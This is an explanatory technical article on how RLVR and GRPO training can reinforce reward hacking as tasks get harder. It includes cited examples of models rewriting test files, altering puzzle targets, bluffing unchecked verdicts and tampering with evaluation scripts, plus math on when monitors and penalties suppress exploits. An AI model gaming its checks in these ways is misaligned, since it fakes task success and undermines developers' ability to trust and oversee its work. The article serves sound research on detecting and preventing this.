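# Solving the task or exploiting the checker: how expected reward shifts as tasks get harder

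## How a model is rewarded for passing a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program, the checker, can verify. The model attempts a task several times, the checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, where the checker compares the model's answer with a known solution, and for code, where it runs the model's code against tests. Training also makes answers that pass the check without solving the task more likely, a result researchers call reward hacking.

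People often argue that training favors reward hacking once a task is so hard that a trick passes the checker more often than an honest attempt does. Whether that is right depends on how a pass changes the model. A small puzzle is enough to show how this works.

### A puzzle with two ways to pass

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training environment based on the arithmetic game Countdown. The model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 6 and 25 and the target is 94, then 4 × 25 − 6 is a solution. The puzzle comes as two Python files. The first, solution.py, contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression. The second, test.py, contains a function that checks the arithmetic and whether the numbers are used correctly.

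The model can fill the slot with a correct expression, but it can also edit everything else in the two files. It can change the target to 35 and submit 4 + 6 + 25, or rewrite the function in test.py so that it returns True for anything. All three responses pass test.py and earn the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues ran a second check against the original puzzle, kept its result out of training, and counted a response as reward hacking when it passed test.py but failed the second check. Their trained models used both tricks. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters changed the target in all of its hacks, while a related 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test file.

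The *checker* is the automatic test in such a setup, and a *pass* is a response that it accepts. An *exploit* is a way of passing the checker without solving the intended task. An *honest attempt* is a response aimed at solving the task as intended, whether or not it succeeds.

Whether a passing answer is an exploit depends on what the developer intended. Rewriting a test file is a clear exploit, but a model can also exploit a checker without tampering. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites a study of inductive reasoning in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The models often listed the label of each example instead, and the lists passed because the checker tested only the labels. Mathematics is more contested. Khalifa and colleagues regard answer matching there as so close to the true objective that it leaves no loophole. But *Reward Hacking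 in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a checker of final answers ignores the steps that led to them, so a lucky guess with made-up reasoning can score as well as a valid derivation. The disagreement is about whether the task is only to produce the right number, in which case the guess is a solution, or also to reason soundly, in which case it is an exploit.

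### From a pass to an update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its scores as rewards. *Tulu 3* replaced that second model with a verification function that gives a fixed positive reward for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to verify answers, including algebra software and proof assistants for mathematics, unit tests for code, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games. It says the method's key advantage is that it avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but notes one remaining failure, in which a response passes verification without being correct.

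Training runs in a loop. The training program picks a task *x*, and the model samples one or more responses to it. Each response *y* is called a *rollout*. The model is called the *policy* here, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response, and its adjustable parameters are written θ. The checker returns a reward *R* of 1 or 0 for each rollout, and an update changes θ to make the rewarded rollouts more likely. The next round samples from the updated model.

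The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward *J*, the average of *R* over tasks and rollouts. With rewards of 1 and 0, *J* is the probability that a response passes. Each update moves the parameters in the direction in which *J* rises fastest, its gradient, which has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

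This is the *policy gradient*. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes response *y* more probable. The factor in front of it, the reward minus a baseline *b*, is the *advantage*. Training raises the probability of *y* when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. The formula contains no gradient of the checker, so the checker can be an ordinary program that returns yes or no. The training program can estimate the whole expression by sampling responses and scoring them.

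The *baseline* is a number that may depend on the task but not on the particular response. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so an equal push on every response, weighted by how often each occurs, cancels out. The baseline does affect how noisy the gradient estimate from any one batch of rollouts is. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as a way to reduce this noise, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward of the task as the best choice.

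For example, if 40% of rollouts on a task pass, a baseline of 0.4 gives each pass an advantage of 0.6 and each failure an advantage of −0.4. Without a baseline, a pass would count as 1 and a failure as 0, so failures would contribute nothing to the update.

Nobody knows the expected reward exactly, so training methods estimate it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an established method, does this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need this network. It samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. A response's advantage is then positive if it scored above the group's mean and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often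 needs far more samples per question than other methods because it relies only on comparing answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, scored responses with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the yes-or-no checker used in RLVR, which gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

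In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts on one Countdown puzzle, two pass honestly, one passes through an exploit and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each pass, including the exploit, has an advantage of 0.625, and each failure has an advantage of −0.375. GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which changes their size but not their sign. Real training runs add other terms, such as a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model or a small reward for correct formatting, but none of these terms distinguishes an exploit from an honest solution.

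### Why an exploit pass counts as much as an honest one

In the group of eight, the exploit and the two honest solutions received the same advantage because each earned a reward of 1, and the quality of a response affects the update only through the reward. The exploit also lowered the advantage of each honest solution from 0.75 to 0.625, because its pass raised the group average from 0.25 to 0.375. The updates have equal weights but point in different directions, since the honest solutions make an arithmetic expression more likely and the exploit makes a rewritten test file more likely.

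Moya and colleagues make this point about whole training runs. The RLVR objective depends only on the total probability that the checker accepts a response, not on how that probability is divided between correct and incorrect responses. If the parameters follow the exact gradient, the total probability of acceptance never falls, but the incorrect share of accepted responses may grow, shrink or stay the same.

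Moya and colleagues also prove that the training log alone cannot show whether a model is solving its tasks or exploiting the checker. They compare two cases with the same tasks, starting model and checker. In the first case every accepted response is correct, and in the second some are not. The logged prompts, responses, rewards and gradients have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no monitoring program that relies only on the log can distinguish them. An engineer who reads a rollout and finds a rewritten test file can still recognize the exploit, because she knows from outside the log what the task was supposed to be. To isolate the error of accepting wrong answers, the proof makes the simplifying assumption that the checker never rejects a correct one.

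*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines two reward functions as hackable if, among the policies under consideration, switching from one policy to another can raise the expected reward under the first function while lowering it under the second. In Countdown-Code, the two functions are the result of test.py and the second check on the original puzzle. A policy that makes only honest attempts and solves half the puzzles scores 0.5 on both. A policy that always tries to rewrite the test file, and succeeds nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the first and 0 on the second.

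The definition is very strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a stand-in reward avoids meeting it only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which hardly any practical checker is. The definition also concerns which policies exist, and a given training run may never reach a policy that scores better but is worse, because the run starts from a particular model and can reinforce only what that model produces.

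### Pass rates and difficulty

What a run reinforces depends on how often the model tries each kind of response and how often each kind passes. The *exploit propensity*, *e*, is the share of the model's responses that are exploit attempts, and the remaining 1 − *e* are honest attempts. A response can contain both an honest solution and an exploit, but this simple accounting puts every response in one class or the other. The *honest pass rate*, *p*, is the chance that an honest attempt passes. The *exploit pass rate*, *q*, is the chance that an exploit attempt passes. It can be less than 1 because exploits can fail. For example, a rewritten test.py that crashes gets no reward.

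Multiplying the share of responses that take an approach by the chance that the approach passes gives its *pass frequency*, the share of all responses that pass that way. The pass frequency is (1 − *e*)*p* for honest passes and *eq* for exploit passes. It is easy to confuse *e* with *eq* when reading experiments. The hacking rate of Khalifa and colleagues covers only responses that passed, so it is close to *eq* and excludes failed exploit attempts.

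A realistic starting value for *e* can be very small. *Steering RL Training*, a write-up of a training experiment on LeetCode programming exercises, found that a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, exploited or tried to exploit the grading in 0.09% of its responses before training, which gives *e* = 0.0009. If we assume that the exploit usually works, with *q* = 0.9, then about 90 of 100,000 rollouts are exploit attempts, and about 81 of those pass regardless of *p*. Of the other 99,910 rollouts, which are honest attempts, about 49,955 pass if *p* is 0.5 and about 999 pass if *p* is 0.01.

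A task is *difficult* for a model when *p* is low, so the same task can be easy for one model and nearly hopeless for another. Published labels, such as LeetCode's easy, medium and hard, do not capture this because they are the same for every model. *DeepSeekMath* reports that on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, WizardMath-v1.0, with 70 billion parameters, answered 22.7% correctly, DeepSeekMath-Instruct, with 7 billion, answered 46.8%, and GPT-4 answered 52.9%. These are averages, and a model's chance of solving a particular problem can be far from its average. Training also changes difficulty. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 51.7% of the same problems correctly, so the benchmark had become somewhat easier for it.

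Because *p* depends on both the task and the model, it is estimated by having the model attempt the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) samples rollouts from the model before training and estimates, for every training problem, the probabilities that a response is correct, that it hacks, or that it does neither. When *e* is tiny, the correct share is close to *p*, provided the checker accepts every correct solution and few wrong ones. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) sampled 16 responses on each of 353 LeetCode problems outside its training set, from the starting model and again from the trained ones, and compared the easiest third of the problems with the hardest third. Sixteen samples give only a coarse estimate for any one problem. If the true *p* is 0.5, the usual formula for proportions gives a standard error of 0.125, so averages over a hundred or more problems are much more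 reliable.

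## The basic argument: compare the two pass rates

A model that sometimes solves a task honestly and sometimes exploits the checker earns reward both ways. Its expected reward on the task is the sum of the two pass frequencies:

$$J = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

Suppose training could change only the exploit propensity *e*, while *p* and *q* stayed the same. Expected reward *J* would then change linearly with *e*, from *p* when the model never exploits to *q* when it always does. If *q* is larger than *p*, *J* rises with *e*, so a method that raises expected reward also raises *e*. Since honest attempts pass less often on harder tasks, training should at some level of difficulty switch from favoring honest work to favoring exploits.

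### Deriving the comparison

Training changes *e* only indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. The simplest model of this has a single parameter *u*, which a logistic function turns into a share between 0 and 1:

$$e = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-u)}$$

A large negative *u* means almost no exploits, and *u* = 0 means that half of all responses are exploit attempts. The derivative of *e* with respect to *u* is *e*(1 − *e*), so the gradient of expected reward is

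$$\frac{dJ}{du} = e(1-e)(q-p)$$

The factor *e*(1 − *e*) is positive whenever the model uses both strategies, so the direction of the update depends only on whether *q* or *p* is larger. The speed also depends on *e*. The factor is 0.25 when half of the responses are exploits, and about 278 times smaller at the running example's starting value, *e* = 0.0009. If training follows this gradient at a constant learning rate, exploits stay below 10% of responses for almost 99% of the time they take to go from 0.09% to 50%. A run can therefore show few exploits for a long time while the gradient already points toward them.

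The advantages give the same result. With the expected reward as the baseline, the average advantage is *q* − *J* = (1 − *e*)(*q* − *p*) for an exploit attempt and −*e*(*q* − *p*) for an honest one. If *p* = 0.5 in the running example, these are about +0.40 and −0.0004, so training strongly reinforces each rare exploit attempt and only slightly discourages each honest one.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the same comparison for a GRPO group. Their model must judge whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" always earns a reward *b*, because the training program does not check it. The verdict "buggy" earns a reward *r* only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays, and an honest attempt pays with probability *p*. If *k* of the *n* responses in a group are bluffs,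 the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr-b)$$

With equal rewards of 1, these are the advantages above with *e* = *k*/*n* and *q* = 1. With unequal rewards, the bluff has the higher expected reward when *b* is larger than *pr*. A developer could therefore protect honest work by rewarding it more, but only if the checker can tell honest passes from exploits. An ordinary test suite gives both the same reward.

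### The crossover

To see where the switch happens, let the honest pass rate fall along an S-shaped curve as difficulty *d* rises:

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(g\,(d-d_0)\big)}$$

Here *d*₀ is the difficulty at which half of the honest attempts pass, and *g* sets how steeply the curve falls. Setting *p* equal to *q* and solving for *d* gives the *crossover*, the difficulty at which training stops favoring honest attempts and starts favoring exploits:

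$$d^* = d_0 - \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If exploits pass half the time, the crossover is at *d*₀. If they pass 90% of the time, it is at *d*₀ − 2.2/*g*, where the tasks are still fairly easy for the model. The table gives illustrative values for *q* = 0.9.

| Honest pass rate *p* | *q* − *p* | Gradient at *e* = 0.0009 | Gradient at *e* = 0.5 | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.00004 | −0.0125 | honest attempts |
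| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.00027 | 0.075 | exploits |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.00072 | 0.2 | exploits |
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.00081 | 0.225 | exploits |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.00081 | 0.225 | exploits |

The row for *p* = 0.6 seems implausible. It implies that a model that solves most of its tasks honestly will still drift toward exploits, at a third of the speed of a model that solves none. Finished models do not fit this prediction. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, with shortcuts within reach. The models solved between 76% and 89% of the tasks and exploited in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Thaman did not train the models on these tasks or measure how often each exploit would have worked, so the low rates may also reflect other training that discouraged exploits.

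Thaman also built harder versions of the tasks, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The median successful honest run took 23 tool calls, up from 12. As the argument predicts, exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. But most runs stayed honest even on the hard versions.

However, the implausible result does occur in a controlled setting. Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. They again rewarded one verdict without checking it. One starting model produced a valid honest answer 77% of the time, and an honest success earned about 4% more reward than the bluff, so *pr*/*b* was 0.80, below the threshold of 1. In all three runs at this setting, the model ended up bluffing and gave the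 honest verdict at most 3% of the time.

The experiments tested the threshold in seven conditions, covering the puzzles, two code models and a model that could answer "I don't know" to school mathematics problems. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse. In some runs slightly below 1, the model stayed honest because training raised its success rate before bluffing became dominant. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and many results come from a single run, so the evidence for exactly where the threshold lies is thin, especially for code.

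The bluff in these experiments was always available and always worked, but real exploits often fail. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports how often a coding model passed the tests when repairing real software projects, both overall and when it did something suspicious. The overall pass rate was 59.99%. Of the seven suspicious behaviors, only retrieving an existing solution (72.34%) and looking up a fix elsewhere (61.69%) had higher pass rates. The rate was lower when the model tailored its code to the visible tests (51.62%), tampered with the tests (47.29%), or tampered with the evaluation scripts (41.47%).

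These numbers are only rough estimates of *q* and *p*. The average includes the suspicious runs, and the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it was already failing. The team had also removed some of the easier leaks beforehand. Still, the results suggest that an exploit pass rate of 0.9 is high for many exploits, and a lower *q* moves the crossover to harder tasks.

### Unsolvable tasks and faulty tests

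If no honest attempt can pass, *p* is 0 and the gradient is *e*(1 − *e*)*q*. This is positive for any *q* above zero, so even an exploit that passes once in a thousand attempts earns more expected reward than honest work. Every pass on such a task is an exploit, so training has no honest passes to reinforce.

A task can be unsolvable in this sense without being difficult. Write *s* for the chance that an honest attempt solves the task and *a* for the chance that the checker accepts a correct solution. If the checker rejects all wrong honest attempts, then

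$$p = s \times a$$

When *a* is low, the checker rejects many correct solutions (*false negatives*), so honest attempts get a low pass rate in training, as they would on a hard task, even if the model solves the task every time. Honest attempts pass more often than the exploit only if *s* is larger than *q*/*a*. With *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 1, the model must solve the task more than 90% of the time. With *a* = 0.9, even solving it every time only ties with the exploit, and at any lower *a* the exploit passes more often however good the model is.

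*The Verification Horizon* shows how false negatives arise in practice. The Qwen Team built its training tasks from programmers' changes to public software projects. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the programmers' fix. This confirms that one solution passes, but other correct solutions may still fail. Some tests checked behavior unrelated to the stated task, and some required the output to reproduce a spelling mistake. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. When the team sorted tasks by how often a model passed them, the group that no attempt passed contained far more of these faulty tasks than the group with high pass rates. A pass rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is hard.

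Faulty tests can lower *p* without lowering *q*. A model that rewrites the tests passes whether or not they were fair. A model that finds and copies the programmers' original fix passes even a test that requires the spelling mistake, because the fix contains it, while a correct solution written from scratch fails. The Qwen Team used a second model to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two software benchmarks and similar results on a third.

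Random false negatives do much less damage when there is no exploit to compete with. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO while randomly rejecting some correct answers. The average score over six benchmarks fell from 48.4 with a clean checker to 48.2 when the checker rejected 5% of correct answers and 47.8 at 10%. *TinyV* (2025) proves that false negatives reduce how much a model can learn from each GRPO step. Both results concern slower honest learning, but when a reliable exploit is available, false negatives can also change which strategy training favors.

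### Costs and penalties

Training programs often reward more than a pass. Suppose each response pays a penalty λ per thousand tokens, and honest attempts are on average *L*ₕ thousand tokens long and exploits *L*ₓ thousand. The comparison then becomes

$$q - \lambda L_x \quad \text{against} \quad p - \lambda L_h$$

For example, suppose the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens, an honest attempt takes 4,000 tokens and an exploit takes 1,000. An honest attempt that passes 95% of the time has an expected reward of 0.75, and an exploit that passes 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.85. Without the penalty, the honest attempt would have the higher expected reward. To beat the exploit with the penalty, it would need a pass rate above 105%, so the exploit has the higher expected reward however easy the task is. Exploits are often shorter in practice. In one of Thaman's log-search tasks, the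 honest route took about eight tool calls, while an o3 run found a file with the precomputed answers and copied them in two.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics problems and gave an equal reward for any answer shorter than 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained this way gave a wrong answer in 8 tokens, while a model trained only on correctness gave the right one in 205. They also prove a version of the basic argument. If a short answer always earns its reward, an honest attempt sometimes fails, and no response can earn both rewards, the average GRPO update leads to the short answer from any starting mix of the two. In a 4-billion-parameter model, giving the bonus only for correct answers raised the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts from 0.220 to 0.581.

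A developer can also try to catch exploits. Suppose a monitor catches an exploit attempt with probability *m*, and a caught attempt earns −*c* instead of its usual reward. The expected reward of an exploit attempt falls from *q* to

$$q(1-m) - cm$$

and honest attempts win when

$$m > \frac{q-p}{q+c}$$

On a hard task with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9, the monitor must catch more than 89% of exploits to make honest attempts the better choice if caught exploits earn zero, but only more than 42% if they earn −1. A monitor that catches half of all exploits is therefore good enough only with the penalty, which lowers the expected reward of an exploit from 0.45 to −0.05. On an unsolvable task, honest attempts are never better than exploits if caught exploits earn zero, even if the monitor catches every one. With a penalty of 1, catching 48% is enough.

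In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a stricter second checker examined only a sample of the responses that had passed the first. One version of the method gave caught exploits a negative reward, equivalent to −1 on a scale where an ordinary failure gets 0 and a pass gets 1. The audit doesn't examine failed exploits, so an exploit attempt is worth *q*(1 − 2*m*), which is negative once the audit catches more than half of the exploits that pass. Bottman and Oblomkov report that in this study the sign of the initial GRPO update, calculated from rewards minus the group average, correctly predicted whether an audit would suppress reward hacking in 33 of 39 runs.

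GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can shift the threshold when rewards take more than two values. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate such a shift in their setting, where a bluff and an honest pass earn different amounts. Thresholds like the 42% above are therefore approximate for standard GRPO.

The Qwen Team monitored whole runs, including the commands the model entered and the pages it opened, and penalized suspicious behavior during training. When trained without the monitor, the model passed by a suspicious route in an average of 28.57% of runs across three benchmarks. When trained with it, this fell to 0.56%, while passes without suspicious behavior rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures come from the same monitor, so any exploit it missed counted as a clean pass.

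### When a checker prefers wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar condition from a different starting point. They asked how unreliable a checker can be before training makes a model worse. Their model has two kinds of response, correct and wrong. The checker accepts correct responses at the *true-positive rate*, *T*, and wrong ones at the *false-positive rate*, *F*. If *w* is the share of wrong responses, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO changes *w* on average according to

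$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{T-F}{\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

This is a form of the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A type of organism becomes more common if its fitness is above the population's average, and here the expected advantage plays the role of fitness. Wrong responses become more common if and only if the checker accepts them more often than correct ones (*F* > *T*). Otherwise, checker errors only slow learning.

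The two-strategy model has almost the same form. If *u* follows the gradient of *J*, then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = \eta\,(q-p)\,\big[e(1-e)\big]^2$$

The exploit share replaces the wrong share, *q* replaces *F*, and *p* replaces *T*. The division by σ comes from GRPO's normalization and affects only the speed.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the checker's verdicts at chosen rates and averaged five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

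| Correct answers accepted (*T*) | Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | *T* − *F* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of the difference predicted whether the model improved. The collapse in the last row is much larger than expected from a difference of −0.1. Rad and colleagues note that overlong responses automatically received no reward, which may have increased the false-negative rate as the model got worse. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their analysis shows that with this penalty, wrong answers would still become more common when *F* exceeds *T* but would not take over completely.

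The condition *F* > *T* resembles *q* > *p*, but *T* and *p* measure different things. *T* is the chance that the checker accepts a correct solution, so it corresponds to *a* and does not fall as tasks get harder. The honest pass rate *p* also includes the chance of finding a solution. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds once in a thousand tries, the checker accepts every correct solution, and an exploit passes 90% of the time. *T* is then 1, and no false-positive rate can exceed it, so in Rad and colleagues' model correct answers become more common. In the two-strategy model, *p* is 0.001 and *q* is 0.9, so exploiting has a much higher expected reward.

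Rad and colleagues let training raise the share of correct responses directly. In the two-strategy model, training can only change how often the system attempts the task, so a lucky success makes it try more often without making it any better at the task. Real training probably does some of both, so how much a rare success improves the system's ability matters a great deal.

The false-positive rate *F* is also an average over all wrong responses, most of which are ordinary failures. In the running example, if half of the honest attempts are correct and the checker rejects every honest failure, exploits raise *F* to only about 0.16%, even though 90% of exploit attempts pass. *F* rises as exploits become more common. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to change during training, but their experiments kept them fixed. Bottman and Oblomkov describe their threshold as the same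 sign rule, with the reward for the unchecked verdict in place of the false positive.

### What the comparison assumes

The simple comparison treats honest work and exploiting the checker as mutually exclusive strategies. In practice a response can solve the task and also exploit the checker, so Thaman scored correctness and exploitation separately.

The argument also treats *p* and *q* as fixed, but training is meant to raise *p*, and the model may get better at exploiting too. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the rise in *p* was enough for some runs that started just below the threshold to recover.

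Comparing the two pass rates only works if both strategies appear in the rollouts, because the rates don't account for how often each kind of pass occurs. At *e* = 0 the gradient is exactly zero, whatever the value of *q*, and when *e* or *p* is tiny, most groups contain no pass of the corresponding kind.

Finally, the calculation covers one task at a time. A real model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update on an easy task with an honest solution can change how often the model exploits the checker on a hard one, and vice versa.

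## Hard tasks send few and uneven signals

The gradient *e*(1 − *e*)(*q* − *p*) describes the average update over every response a model could give, but a training step uses only a few rollouts per task, often 8 or 16. When passes are rare, most groups of rollouts produce no update, and the few that contain a pass produce a strong one. This changes how much each task counts when a model trains on many of them, but not which strategy training favors on a single task.

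### When every rollout fails

If all *n* rollouts on a task fail, GRPO's baseline is 0, every advantage is 0, and the task adds nothing to the update. When exploit attempts are negligibly rare, the probability of this is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each rollout passes with probability *p* = 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no pass. At *p* = 0.001, 98% contain none. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of 16 at *p* = 0.01 lowers the share from 85% to 53% but takes four times as much compute.

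*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of eight failures on a problem for which the model could run code. Four rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without running anything, and one ended after a single failed call. The other three ran code in all eight allowed turns and settled on a wrong algorithm. The failures were quite different, but each received a reward of 0, so the GRPO gradient was zero.

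The same happens when every rollout passes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call both kinds of group silent and give their combined probability as *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They applied the formula to Big-Math, which records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems in 64 attempts. They found that 44% of groups would be silent with 8 rollouts per problem, and 17% with 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick count these as silent at any group size. This slightly overestimates the share of silent groups, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts.

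*DRIFT* (2026) calculates where GRPO works reliably. If *p* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures. Outside that range the share falls quickly. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had zero gradient at the worst point of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. Weaker models fail more problems, so the correlation alone does not show that zero-gradient groups lowered their performance.

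On an unsolvable task, the only groups that produce an update are those with an exploit pass. In the running example, about 1.3% of groups of 16 contain one. Otherwise, as *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) explains, the model can improve on such tasks only through the weights they share with somewhat easier ones.

### A lone pass gets the largest advantage

Suppose *k* of the *n* rollouts pass. The average reward is *k*/*n*, and the standard deviation of the rewards is

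$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}$$

After the division by σ, GRPO's advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-k/n}{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-k/n}{\sigma} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same formulas. If only one of 16 rollouts passes, its advantage is √15, or 3.87. If 12 pass, each has an advantage of √(4/12), or 0.58. So if the only pass on a hard task is an exploit, training reinforces it 6.7 times as strongly as an exploit on a task where 12 of 16 rollouts pass.

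Dividing by σ accounts for only part of this difference. If we only subtracted the average, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.25, a ratio of 3.75. A lone pass counts for more in a larger group, and one pass among 64 has an advantage of 7.9. Implementations differ slightly. *SPPO* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which is a little larger and lowers the advantage of 3.87 to 3.75.

A single honest pass also gets 3.87. The rule favors rare passes of any kind, so it helps exploits most on tasks where honest attempts hardly ever pass.

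The formulas also give the average effect on a rare exploit attempt. Let *K* be the number of passes among the other *n* − 1 rollouts. Replacing a failure with a pass raises a rollout's advantage by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-K-1}{K+1}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n-K}}$$

*W* is the average of this quantity over all possible groups. An exploit attempt passes with probability *q* and an honest one with probability *p*, so their expected advantages differ by (*q* − *p*)*W*. When exploits are rare, an honest attempt's expected advantage is close to zero, so (*q* − *p*)*W* is almost exactly the expected advantage of an exploit attempt. The table shows (*q* − *p*)*W* for *q* = 0.9 and groups of 16.

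| Honest pass rate *p* | *q* − *p* | *W* | Exploit attempt, GRPO | Exploit attempt, average subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.84 |

As *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, *q* − *p* roughly doubles but the expected advantage under GRPO more than quadruples, so comparing pass rates alone understates how much the advantage grows.

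### How normalization changes the balance between tasks

*W* is always positive, so on a single task with yes-or-no rewards, normalization leaves the crossover at *p* = *q*.

The update from a training batch of many tasks can change sign. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that dividing by σ, the standard deviation of rewards across a task's sampled responses, reweights each task by a factor that depends on those responses and the current policy. The average GRPO update therefore generally differs from the gradient of expected reward.

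Suppose a model has the same small exploit propensity on all tasks, exploits pass 33% of the time, and groups have 16 rollouts. Half of the tasks have an honest pass rate of 0.6 and half have 0.1. The exploit pass rate minus the honest pass rate, *q* − *p*, is −0.27 on the easier tasks and +0.23 on the harder ones. If training only subtracts the average reward, every task has the same weight, and the update favors honest attempts because the negative difference is larger. Under GRPO, the weights are about 1.97 for the easier tasks and 2.85 for the harder ones, so the weighted differences are −0.53 and +0.66. The pooled update now favors exploits, although honest attempts pass more often across the batch.

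The opposite can also happen, because very easy tasks have large weights too. Suppose exploits pass 90% of the time, three quarters of the tasks have *p* = 0.99, and the rest have *p* = 0.6. Subtracting only the average gives a pooled update that slightly favors exploits. GRPO's update favors honest attempts, because it gives the easy tasks, where honest attempts pass more often than exploits, almost twice the weight of the others. So the effect of normalization on reward hacking depends on the mix of tasks.

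Descriptions of this bias can sound contradictory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, uses the example of a group split 7 to 1, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages, and concludes that GRPO pays most attention to tasks that are almost decided. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where the bracket is the difference between the average gradient directions of passing and failing responses. Since σ is largest for an even split, an evenly split group gives the largest update. Both are right. In a lopsided group each rare response has a large advantage, but there are few of them. Without the division, the factor in front would be σ², which shrinks even faster as the group becomes lopsided. Dividing by σ therefore raises the share of the total update that comes from very easy and very hard tasks.

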